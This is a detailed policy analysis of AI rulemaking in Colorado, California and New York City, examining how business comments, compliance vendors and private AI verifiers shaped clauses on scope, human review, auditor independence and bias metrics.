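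The Chamber still called the human review rule too prescriptive in October, so the office had not accepted its main request. Some companies already had a commercial interest in the detail. Truyo, which sells AI compliance software, had turned the proposed rules into a checklist that included audit trails of reviewers, timestamps and evidence. The checklist is marketing and does not show that Truyo asked for the clause.

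### Practical mistakes

Parts of the September letter are the kind of help agencies hope to get from comments. The August draft gave companies 24 hours to provide instructions to a person who requested them by post, and the Chamber pointed out that this was unrealistic for physical mail. The Chamber also noticed that an example about a bank sending a debt to a collection agency did not fit the draft's own definition of a financial service.

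The August draft required companies to follow generally recognised standards for making web pages usable by people with disabilities, such as version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, and incorporated that version into the rule. The Chamber also asked for the rule to refer to whichever version was current, or an equivalent standard. This would keep the rule from going out of date, but it would also let the World Wide Web Consortium, the private body that writes the guidelines, change Colorado's requirements without a comment period in the state.

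### The start date

The office had little room to move the start date. According to the Colorado Attorney General, the statute takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires rules by then. Davis Polk says the law starts only if the office finishes the rules in time. If that is correct, a slow rulemaking could have delayed the law.

In September the Chamber asked for a grace period or, failing that, a clear statement that the office would use its discretion in the early months. The office roughly met the second request by saying in its cover letter to the interim draft that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In October the Chamber objected that this statement was not binding. It asked for a twelve-month delay or, if that was not possible, staged deadlines or a written policy within the rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported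 that technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the timetable at the October 26 hearing.

The complaint is reasonable, since companies could not know their exact duties until shortly before those duties began. Lenient enforcement reduces the penalties for honest mistakes and leaves people's rights in the written rules, but it weakens those rights for as long as it lasts. The office could have adopted the same policy without any letters, because a small consumer protection section would probably start with the worst cases.

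### What the other side wanted

Three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, sent a joint letter on the day of the hearing. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

The complaints from both sides, the rule on naming sources and the new list of third parties are all evidence against the idea that the office simply followed the Chamber, though the complaints don't show that it found the right balance. The Chamber's clearest gain was on scope, which matters more than any single duty because a company whose software falls outside the law doesn't have to name its sources, reveal a score or offer a review.

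The reasons for most of the changes remain unclear. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), which accompanied the August draft, gives a purpose for each group of rules, such as making people's rights easy to use. It does not explain why the department chose each requirement, and it warns that comments might lead to "significant changes". The interim draft was also not binding, so the final rules could still reverse any of these results.

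### How California's rules became narrower

The California rules that companies recommended to Colorado had been much broader in draft. The California Privacy Protection Agency began its formal rulemaking in November 2024 with a definition that covered technology used to execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. The last phrase covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, such as a score a recruiter relied on. The agency removed that phrase in May 2025. The final rules, which it adopted that July, cover the recruiter's software only if the employer uses its output without meaningful human involvement.

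The agency narrowed other parts as well. It removed behavioural advertising and the profiling of people in public places from the ADMT rules. The draft's list of important decisions had included insurance and criminal justice, but the final list covers only finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The agency also limited the cases in which companies must assess the risks of training AI on personal information. It replaced a single two-year deadline for cybersecurity audits with staged dates from 2028 to 2030, with the latest date for companies with the lowest revenue.

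The agency first estimated the direct cost of the whole package at about $3.5 billion in the first year. After the May changes, its estimate for the ADMT rules alone fell from about $834 million to $143 million, and it expected about 90% of the businesses originally covered by those rules to fall outside them. Most of the saving therefore came from excluding businesses rather than from finding cheaper ways to give people the same rights. The estimates include what companies would spend but not what a rejected applicant loses when the rules no longer apply.

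Business groups had asked for a narrower definition and lower costs, and powerful officials also objected to the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 to warn that the rules could harm innovation, and some state legislators argued that the agency was exceeding its authority. Alastair Mactaggart, a member of the agency's board and a main backer of the state's privacy law, had voted against starting the formal process because he thought the draft went too far. They all pressed in the same direction, so nobody can isolate the effect of the comment letters. Pressure from the governor is at least as plausible an explanation as the letters, although businesses may also have lobbied him.

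Whether the narrower definition corrected an error depends on what the agency was supposed to do. Zweifel-Keegan describes the law's provision on automated decisions as essentially a placeholder that the rules had to fill, so the law's text supported either definition less than Colorado's statute supports the broader of its two tests. People who thought the agency was making general AI policy under a privacy law could call the change a correction. The change also removed a right that the draft would have given to job applicants whose scores recruiters take seriously.

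California's final rules still give some people more than Colorado's do, because covered businesses must usually let a person opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human with authority to overturn them. Companies writing to Colorado relied on California mainly where its rules were narrower. In September the Chamber also asked Colorado for a safe harbour, or a presumption of compliance, for businesses that follow California's rules. Colorado would have to word such a clause carefully, because an employer whose recruiters review every score may have no duties under California's ADMT rules and could claim to comply with them without telling applicants anything.

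## How compliance vendors gain or lose from a rule's wording

The clauses that companies disputed in Colorado and California also affect how much compliance vendors can sell. Under a narrower definition of automated decision-making, an audit firm may lose a customer because an employer doesn't have to pay for an audit. Vendors don't all gain from the same wording, because some sell audits, others sell software that replaces auditors, and the largest also sell the AI that the rules cover.

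### Clauses that create demand

A simple formula gives the size of the market that a rule creates:

yearly sales = firms covered × share complying × checks per year × price per check × share bought from outside

In a hypothetical example, a state requires 10,000 employers to check their hiring software once a year. If 20% comply and outside auditors do every check at $10,000 each, the auditors earn $20 million a year. If the state covers only the 2,000 largest employers and the compliance rate stays the same, the auditors' sales fall to $4 million. If it also lets employers do half of the checks themselves, sales fall to $2 million.

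Other clauses change other parts of the formula. Each row below starts again from the original $20 million, and the effects are also invented.

| Clause | Assumed effect | Yearly sales |
|---|---|---|
| Checks due twice a year | Two checks instead of one | $40 million |
| Safe harbour for employers that complete a check | Compliance rises from 20% to 60% | $60 million |
| Only accredited auditors may do the check | Price rises to $15,000 | $30 million |
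| A named metric that software can calculate | Price falls to $2,000 | $4 million |

One clause can change both the size of the market and each vendor's share of it. Requiring accreditation might raise the price so much that fewer employers comply, and it moves sales towards firms that already hold the credential. A simple metric shrinks the whole market, but a software company could still do well by taking most of the remaining $4 million from the auditors. A required report format helps a vendor whose product already produces it.

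A safe harbour can be worth more to vendors than a mandate that nobody enforces, because it gives customers a reason to buy a compliance check, though it also encourages them to choose the cheapest one that qualifies.

California's final rules on automated decisions used a narrower definition that left out many businesses. If those businesses would have bought as much as the others, vendors lost about 90% of the sales the rules could have brought them.

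### The market for AI audits and governance software

Some of the most detailed official figures come from Britain, where officials use the term "AI assurance" for audits, testing, certification and related tools. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in this market in 2024, with about £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus what they spent on supplies). The roadmap also counts 161 "UK-based" assurance firms without reconciling the two numbers, so the market's boundaries are unclear.

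*What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the British professional body for IT, reports that only 84 of the 524 companies specialise in AI assurance. They account for about £360 million of the total, so most of the value comes from companies that also do other work. The government describes independent third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market.

Market forecasts vary widely. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continues, while the government hopes for £18.8 billion if it can remove barriers to AI adoption. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a forecast that the global market will grow from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which would require it to more than double every year.

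Such numbers are best read as a seller's forecast, but they also appear in policy arguments. The European think tank interface cited the $276 billion figure when it argued that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could encourage outside evaluations and expand the assurance market. The forecast probably depends partly on governments adopting rules of this kind, so it is weak evidence for adopting them.

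Large organisations are the main customers for AI governance software, which keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems, assesses their risks and records compliance. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, compared ten of these platforms. Collibra charged $170,000 a year and IBM $36,000 for a basic package, while VerifyWise charged $799 a month. Several vendors did not publish prices. Yang and colleagues say many of the products are too expensive for small organisations, which may have the fewest in-house lawyers.

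Some compliance vendors also supply the AI. *AGL-1* (2026) describes governance products from Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and IBM, including tools that give AI agents identities and enforce policies on what they may do. A customer that already runs its models on one company's cloud may find that company's compliance tools the easiest to add. A rule that accepts records from such tools could therefore strengthen the cloud company's position even without naming the company.

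The market for checking the most advanced, or "frontier", models is much smaller. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of these models, mostly at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. METR, one of the best-known non-profits, had between 21 and 50 staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025) described AI assurance in general as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

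Laws can require audits before there are enough auditors. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois's AI safety act relies on a profession that does not yet exist. A shortage would let established auditors charge more and would put pressure on officials to accept less qualified auditors.

Few audits may happen unless they are required. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in ten years, while researchers have found 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. They attribute the gap to a lack of funded demand and ask development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants. The Eticas Foundation, which published the paper, does such evaluations,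 so it could benefit from this advice. Auditors can also be refused access, as Amnesty International was when it tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana.

### What vendors ask governments for

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on technology policy, asked how government could hold AI developers accountable. Some organisations that answered also did the work they wanted government to require. NTIA's *Required evaluations* quotes the Alignment Research Center, which wrote that regulators might need to require tests for dangerous capabilities in models much more capable than existing ones. The centre's evaluation team, which later became METR, was then testing models for AI developers. The centre stood to gain work from such a requirement, but it was a non-profit with unusual expertise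 in these tests, so its advice could still be sound.

The trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft and IBM, asked NTIA for mandatory impact assessments by companies that develop or use AI. But in 2026 BSA opposed a California bill that would have the state designate independent organisations to assess AI. It argued that auditing methods were still developing and that official designation could favour particular methods too early.

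These positions are compatible, because a company can usually do an impact assessment in-house, often with software from a BSA member. In the formula, mandatory assessments raise the number of checks, while leaving them in-house keeps the money away from outside auditors. IBM opposed mandatory outside audits in its letter on the AI Action Plan, a position that also suits a company that must obey AI rules and sells software for internal compliance. Neither letter shows that sales were the motive, and BSA's warning about immature methods is reasonable.

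Commenters also disagreed about letting developers check their own work. NTIA's *Independent evaluations* quotes one who called self-certification "a clear conflict of interest". NTIA agreed that companies may judge themselves too gently, but noted that forcing them to publish internal reviews could make those reviews less honest. It also pointed out that outside audits need agreed criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Vendors have a lot to gain from helping to write those criteria.

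Audit firms also address local governments, as BABL AI did when New York City was writing its hiring-audit rule. Eticas, which sells bias audits, published its suggestions after the rule took effect. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a "lite" Eticas product that does the city's required calculations for a fraction of the cost of a manual audit. The paper recommends that future laws require documentation throughout a system's life, including the stages before and after the AI model produces its output, which Eticas's full product covers.

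The wider audit could be better for job applicants, since a fair ranking doesn't guarantee that employers make fair decisions afterwards. It would also move customers from a cheaper product to a more comprehensive one. The paper also proposes that regulators rerun a small random sample of audits in depth to check the data that companies gave their auditors. This suggestion fits Eticas's commercial interest less well, because the checks could expose mistakes in its own work as well as its competitors'.

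Vendors can also help decide who counts as qualified. The British government has set up a consortium to develop an AI assurance profession. BCS leads the consortium's work on professional standards, and a trade association leads its industry advisory group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*. BCS already offers AI certificates and has called for a register of assurance professionals. It knows how to run such schemes, but it could also earn fees from the qualification it helps to design.

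### Lessons from financial regtech

Financial companies have bought compliance technology for much longer, so their experience may hint at the effects of AI rules. In *RegTech*, Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues (2024) studied American brokers after the SEC tightened its requirements on internal controls in 2014. The affected brokers invested heavily in software and hardware, then later used some of it for other purposes and made modest savings from fewer customer complaints and less misconduct.

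The savings did not cover the cost. Profits fell, especially at small brokers, while acquisitions increased and the industry became more concentrated. The study measures concentration among the brokers that bought the technology, not among the vendors that sold it. Both the new rule and the software caused these effects. Still, the findings give reason to doubt vendors who promise that compliance will pay for itself. AI rules could similarly favour large developers over small ones.

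The supplier market can become concentrated too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* (2024) reported that three companies supplied more than 70% of American banks with core systems, the software that records accounts and transactions. These systems do much more than compliance, so the figure is only a rough guide to concentration among compliance vendors. But a bank that relies on one supplier for its records may find it hard to buy compliance tools elsewhere.

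Dependence on a supplier can also affect the regulator. In May 2019 a malware attack led Wolters Kluwer to take its tax software offline, and many American accountants could not use it for several days. The Internal Revenue Service gave affected filers extra time to submit some returns. If most employers used the same product for AI audits, a failure or a mistake in it could force a regulator to choose between penalising thousands of them and relaxing the rule. The EU now directly supervises critical technology suppliers to financial companies under a law that has applied since January 2025.

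### Who interprets the law

Compliance software can also change what a rule means in practice. Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor, argued this in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), mainly about software for managing financial and corporate risk. Laws often set broad standards and leave companies to work out the details. When a company buys software to do this, programmers must turn the standard into questions, thresholds and categories. Managers may then trust the output without knowing the programmers' choices, and regulators may never see them.

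Under Colorado's interim draft, whether the law applies depends on whether a person reviewed the score and whether that person also considered other substantial information. Suppose a vendor sells employers a program that asks only, "Did a person review the score?" If the recruiter ticks "yes", the program records that the law does not apply and sends the applicant no explanation. If 500 employers use the program, they will all make the same mistake, and their records will look complete.

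Yang and colleagues found that four of the compliance platforms they examined turn each law into a questionnaire, which they call "hard-coded and inflexible". Vendors usually keep the details confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check how a product interprets the law.

The researchers' own tool, PASTA, instead uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with five laws. This takes under two minutes and costs about $3. PASTA's judgements about violations matched those of experts moderately well, with a correlation of 0.63. The tool is more flexible than a questionnaire, but its users still depend on an interpretation that does not come from a court or regulator. If tools this cheap became reliable, they would reduce the prices other vendors could charge.

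Lawyers and managers misread laws too, but software makes the same mistake consistently, so a regulator that finds an error can ask the vendor to correct it for every customer at once. Bamberger's argument therefore supports opening compliance software to inspection more than it supports avoiding it.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how companies' own practices can become part of the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but barely specified what employers had to do to prevent it. Personnel managers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures. They told employers that such procedures would protect them in court, although this claim had little legal support at first. As the procedures became common, judges increasingly accepted them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this "legal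 endogeneity", because the law comes partly from the organisations it governs.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues studied 1,024 federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to defer to employers' procedures without examining whether the procedures worked. The researchers inferred deference from what judges wrote, and some of the procedures may have worked well, but the study shows that a court can mistake a familiar practice for an effective one.

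A vendor's interpretation of a rule can spread to hundreds of customers, and a court may later treat it as normal practice. Colorado requires human review of some decisions where such review is "commercially reasonable". If most employers buy software that gives reviewers one screen of data and a button to confirm the result, an employer could argue that nothing more is commercially reasonable. Companies could also cite the practice in their next comment letters as evidence that a stricter rule would be disruptive.

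The Chamber of Commerce complains about prescriptive rules, and a detailed rule on human review does limit companies' choices. But the regulator writes that rule in public, and anyone can comment on it. If the rule leaves the details open, vendors may fill them in privately.

### Private verifiers licensed by government

Some policymakers want to go further and let private organisations check AI developers under a government licence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license several organisations with technical expertise and independence from industry. A developer could choose one of them, follow its safety standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, the developer would gain a safe harbour from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection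 if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

Ball argues that a single regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, and that lawsuits would leave the first standards to judges and juries who lack technical expertise. He says competing verifiers could try different methods, operate across state lines and specialise, for instance in models that anyone can download. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes a similar case for having government set the safety outcomes and licensed organisations check whether AI systems achieve them. Fathom is the main group promoting these "independent verification organisations", and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote the proposal.

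The idea has spread quickly. Fathom (2026) welcomed a Virginia law that orders a study of verifiers and praised Connecticut legislators for passing a voluntary pilot. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft bill under which a federal centre would license verifiers to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risks. According to Fathom, the verifiers would report serious problems to the federal attorney general and to those of participating states.

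California's governor signed SB 813, a law on verifiers, in September. Fathom was the bill's source, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A 2025 version would have had applicants audit their own independence, including their funding, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law is voluntary and requires verifiers to be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. California also created a state registry for AI auditors, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports.

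Critics object that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up approving them without proper scrutiny. Many contributors to their paper work for organisations that could sell or promote such audits, so they are criticising a business model that might benefit them.

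The problem is worse because only a few companies build frontier models. A verifier with five clients could lose a fifth of its income by offending one. Developers also control access to their unreleased models, so even a non-profit that takes no fees may worry about losing its next chance to test one. A firm that sells both advice and audits may also have to judge systems it helped to design, a conflict that *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes as serious.

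Verifiers may also depend on developers for computing resources. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 in AI model credits that METR used to investigate a hack at the AI company Hugging Face. This doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings, but few independent organisations could pay that much themselves, and a developer could refuse to pay for an investigation it disliked.

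A safe harbour could give companies a reason to buy AI audits even when the audits are weak, just as official recognition gave issuers of mortgage securities a reason to buy poor credit ratings. American regulators recognised certain rating agencies and wrote their ratings into financial rules, while the sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The sellers' payments explain only part of this, since the agencies also relied on bad assumptions about house prices.

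Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a verifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose the safe harbour. Companies would then have a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lenient. The threat could work, but only if officials were willing to revoke licences. With few verifiers, one revocation might expose a large part of the industry to lawsuits, including developers that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might hesitate. Clients who feared losing their protection would also have a motive to keep quiet about a problem.

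The terms of the safe harbour also affect verifiers' income. Developers would join voluntarily, and broader protection from lawsuits would attract more of them, so verifiers have a commercial reason to lobby for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology cautions in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

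California has yet to write much of the important wording. According to CalMatters, a state agency must act on the selection and regulation of verifiers by January 1, 2028, and hold working groups to gather views on standards and procedures. Would-be verifiers can use those groups to argue for tests they already know how to run, and developers can argue for tests they expect to pass.

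## New York City's hiring-audit rule, clause by clause

Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in November 2021, was one of the first laws in the world to require independent audits of software for bias. An employer may not use an automated tool to decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law didn't specify who counted as independent, which tools it covered or how auditors should measure bias, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to settle these points in a rule.

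The department published a first draft on September 23, 2022, a second on December 23 and the final rule in April 2023, and it took comments on both drafts. Its *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) collects the letters on the second draft, some of which also describe what their senders had asked for in October. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains the final text and lists the main changes made after each round of comments.

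The letters came from companies with different interests. ADP and Workday sell personnel software, HireVue and Sapia.ai sell interview software, and Indeed runs a job site. BABL AI and Holistic AI sell audits, and Credo AI sells software for AI governance. Employers' associations, academics and civil rights groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), also wrote.

| Clause | December 2022 draft | Requests in January 2023 | Final rule |
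|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Outsiders only | ADP, US Chamber of Commerce: allow in-house auditors again | Outsiders only |
| Tools covered | Score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions | BABL AI, CDT: cover more. Chamber: cover less | Same as December |
| Machine learning | Three conditions | HireVue: third condition is mistaken. BABL AI: drop the definition | Third condition removed |
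| Applicant numbers | Missing from the example for scoring tools | BABL AI, CDT: add them | Added |
| Very small groups | No exception | Holistic AI, Sapia.ai: set or clarify a minimum | Auditor may leave groups under 2% out of the ratios |
| Unknown race or sex | No category | Partnership for New York City: add one | Number published, but no ratio |
| Shared audits | Allowed if the employer adds any data it has | ADP: keep. CDT: restrict | Allowed, with examples |
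| Test data | Only if real data are insufficient | Chamber, BSA, SAP: allow more use | Only if real data are insufficient |
| Publication | Rates and ratios for each group | Chamber, BSA, Workday: a summary statement instead | Rates and ratios for each group |
| Metric for scores | Shares above the median | Indeed, Credo AI, Holistic AI: look at other cut-offs | Shares above the median |

### Who may do the audit

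The first draft defined an independent auditor as a person or group "not involved in using or developing" the tool, so an employer's own staff could qualify if they worked in another department. The second draft excluded anyone who worked for the employer or the tool's supplier during the audit, or who had a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

ADP, the Chamber, BSA, Workday, SAP, Indeed and the trade group TechNet all asked the department to reverse this. ADP argued that a company's own experts often know its systems best. TechNet expected outside audits to take up to twice as long. Indeed estimated that only about 200 people in the country were qualified to do them, and warned that a backlog could force employers to switch off their tools.

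Several companies also objected that AI auditors had no common standards or professional body. That is a reason to write standards, but not to prefer in-house auditors, who would lack them too. Indeed conceded in its letter that both kinds of auditor could set their own parameters. Expertise in the software also matters less for this rule than for a deeper audit. An auditor can do the minimum calculation, which divides one group's rate by another's, without knowing how the software works, although choosing suitable data takes judgement.

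BABL AI and Resolution Economics, a consulting firm that advises employers on these tools, welcomed the stricter definition. CDT, which had also commented in the first round (*CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules*, 2022), said the change reflected its recommendations. It also wanted the rule to require auditors to exercise impartial judgement, not merely be "capable of" it. The department kept its December wording, so neither the companies nor CDT got the clause changed in the second round.

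The employer or supplier still chooses and pays the auditor. Jiahao Chen, owner of the consultancy Responsible Artificial Intelligence, pointed out that a strict reading of "financial interest" could include the audit fee and so disqualify every commercial auditor. Chen also warned that a client could limit which tests the auditor ran or published, or put the audit under attorney-client privilege. The final definition addresses none of these problems.

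The Partnership for New York City, a business group, predicted that the clause would be "a boon to individuals holding themselves out as auditors". It did help them, because it raises the share of checks bought from outside, a term in the earlier formula for a vendor's market, to 100%.

### Which tools the rule covers

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The first draft narrowed this to three situations: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to "overrule or modify" conclusions from other factors. The department deleted "or modify" in the second draft, saying it wanted to give the definition greater focus.

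BABL AI wrote that employers very rarely use tools in any of these ways, because recruiters usually see a score next to other information about the candidate. It asked the department to drop the three tests and keep the statute's wording. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, wanted to restore "or modify" and delete the requirement that a score outweigh every other criterion. The Chamber wanted to keep only the first test, so that the rule would not cover a tool if the employer considered anything else. It also asked the department to exempt automated résumé searches.

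The weight test can give odd results. The research institute Data & Society described an employer that gives a software score 20% of the weight and eight other factors 10% each. The score outweighs each of the other factors, so the rule seems to cover it. But if the employer combined the eight factors into a single "recruiter's assessment" worth 80%, the rule would no longer cover the score, even though its influence would be the same. The New York Civil Liberties Union noted that an employer could use two tools with equal weight and audit neither. Credo AI added that very few organisations measure such weights.

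Two members of the City Council also objected. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired its technology committee, wrote, "I fear we are gutting much of the original intent of this law." Legislators' comments after a vote are weak evidence of what a law means, but this law's text supports the objection, because a tool can substantially assist a decision without being the most important factor in it.

Like some audit sellers and worker representatives, two former leaders of pymetrics, which makes hiring assessments, wanted broader coverage. The two argued that the rule should cover traditional computer-scored tests as well as AI, because employers could otherwise avoid audits by going back to older tests. A broader rule would also have placed the same duty on pymetrics's older competitors.

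The department rejected the requests from both sides and kept the three tests, but it added a sentence to one example. Under that sentence, an employer that uses a tool to screen résumés needs an audit even if the tool plays no part in the final hiring decision. The December version of the example, as Resolution Economics quoted it, lacked this sentence. TruEra, which sells AI testing software, and the audit firm ORCAA had both asked for examples of this kind of early screening. The addition makes it harder for an employer to avoid an audit by arguing that a human made the final choice, but the employer could still argue that the score was not the main factor at the screening stage.

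A smaller edit also limited the rule. The first draft defined screening as deciding whether "someone" should advance in the hiring process. The second replaced "someone" with a "candidate for employment" or an employee being considered for promotion. A candidate is a person who has applied for a specific job, so the rule does not cover software that decides who sees a job advertisement or software that searches a database for people who have not applied.

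CDT had asked in the first round for the rule to cover targeted job advertising, so this change went against its request. The employment law firm Seyfarth Shaw had also sent a letter, *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), but in its list of changes the department neither mentioned the edit nor attributed it to anyone. In January TechNet asked the department to go further and define screening only as a decision to reject someone, but the department refused.

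### What counts as machine learning

Local Law 144 applies to tools based on "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The December draft gave this whole phrase one definition with three conditions, and a tool had to meet all of them:

1. It generates a prediction or a classification.
2. A computer at least partly chooses the inputs, their relative importance and other parameters.
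3. The developer refines the inputs and parameters through cross-validation or with training and testing data.

Cross-validation means repeatedly building a model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. HireVue pointed out that this is good practice but not necessary for machine learning, so under the draft, a developer that skipped it could have escaped the law. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, independently raised the same problem.

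The final rule removed the third condition, and the department said it had changed the definition to expand its scope. This is the clearest case in the docket of technical knowledge improving the rule. HireVue sells the kind of tool the law regulates, and it asked for a change that would bring more tools under the law. It may have gained a little, because less careful competitors would now face the same duty, but its point was correct.

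BABL AI wanted to remove the whole definition because simple formulas can also discriminate. Credo AI gave the example of a program that scores applicants by counting the keywords their résumés share with a job description. If people choose the keywords and their weights, the program fails the second condition, which the department kept with only a small change, so the rule doesn't cover it even if the keywords favour men.

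### Small groups and missing information

An impact ratio can be misleading when it is based on few people. In an example in the department's final rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, or 41.2%. It selects 215 of 412 white men, or 52.2%, the highest rate. The women's impact ratio is 0.789, just below 0.8, the threshold that American employment specialists commonly treat as a warning sign. If the tool had selected one more woman from this group, the ratio would have been 0.90.

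The December draft gave the number of applicants in its example for tools that select people, but not for tools that score them. BABL AI and CDT asked for these numbers, and the final rule requires employers to publish them. The numbers matter when a group is small. In another of the final rule's examples, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men tie for the highest scoring rate, 75%, but there are only four of them. If one fewer had scored above the median, their impact ratio would have fallen from 1.00 to about 0.67.

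Holistic AI asked how auditors should treat such small groups, and noted that federal guidance calls for this analysis only for groups that make up at least 2% of the labour force. Sapia.ai suggested a minimum of 30 people, or a percentage such as 2% of the sample, which it admitted was arbitrary. The department set the threshold at 2% of the data. An auditor may leave a smaller group out of the ratios but must explain why and still report the group's number of applicants and selection or scoring rate.

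A percentage is a poor guide to reliability because it doesn't account for sample size. The scoring example covers 168 people, so a group of four makes up 2.4% and stays in the calculation. In a sample of 100,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people (1.9%), though that is easily enough for a useful comparison. The fixed minimum number that Sapia.ai suggested would have dealt with the problem more directly.

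Employers also don't know the race or sex of many applicants, who may decline to state it. BSA described an employer with 1,000 applicants, only 750 of whom disclose this information. The Partnership for New York City asked for an "unknown" category, and the Retail Council of New York State complained that the examples had no such category. The final rule excludes these applicants from the ratios but requires employers to publish how many there are. The business groups' complaint led to more disclosure, although the rule doesn't limit the share of unknowns.

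BSA, the Chamber and Workday also wanted employers to publish a summary statement on adverse impact instead of detailed rates and ratios. BSA argued that detailed figures could deter applicants from groups with low selection rates. The department refused. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. Without detailed figures, the audit would have had little effect on anyone outside the company.

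### One audit for many employers

According to ADP, several commenters on the first draft wanted every employer to have its own audit, even if many used the same tool. The second draft let employers share an audit. An employer could rely on an audit that used other employers' data if it had contributed its own data or had never used the tool. ADP, which serves more than a million employers, praised this change for sparing small and medium-sized businesses duplicate work. Sharing also lets a software company arrange one audit for many customers, so audit firms have fewer audits to sell.

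CDT wanted auditors to use all of an employer's own data, add other employers' data only where necessary and show the two separately. An invented example shows the danger of mixing them:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

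Employer B could publish the shared result of 0.95, even though the tool selects women there at less than half the rate it selects men. Resolution Economics raised the related problem that a trucking company using a tool for the first time could rely on an audit based on nurses and air traffic controllers, even if the tool used different algorithms for those jobs.

The department kept shared audits and confirmed in an example that even an employer with enough data for its own audit may use a shared one if it contributes its data. This saves money, but applicants cannot tell how the tool performs at the company they are applying to. CDT's proposal to show the employer's own figures separately would have solved much of this problem without a second audit, at least for employers with enough data.

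The Chamber, BSA and SAP asked for more freedom to use test data, meaning data that don't come from an employer's real use of the tool. The department allowed test data only when real data are insufficient. Resolution Economics had warned that someone could construct test data to make a biased tool look fair. Workday made a better argument about privacy, noting that nothing in the draft stopped auditors from reusing or selling applicants' personal information. The final clause on data doesn't prohibit this either.

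### From average scores to the median

Many tools give candidates a score and leave the employer to choose a pass mark. The first draft compared groups' average scores:

impact ratio = group's average score ÷ highest group's average score

The second draft and the final rule instead use the median, the score that divides all the applicants into two equal halves:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ everyone in the group

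impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ highest group's scoring rate

The first formula depended on the scale of the scores. If two groups average 40 and 50, the lower group's impact ratio is 0.80. Adding 100 points to everyone's score changes the ratio to 140 ÷ 150, or 0.93, without changing anyone's rank. The median formula gives the same answer on both scales. TruEra wrote that the new formula was in line with its recommendation of October 21, 2022, and solved this problem. The close match suggests that TruEra influenced the change, although others may have proposed the same thing.

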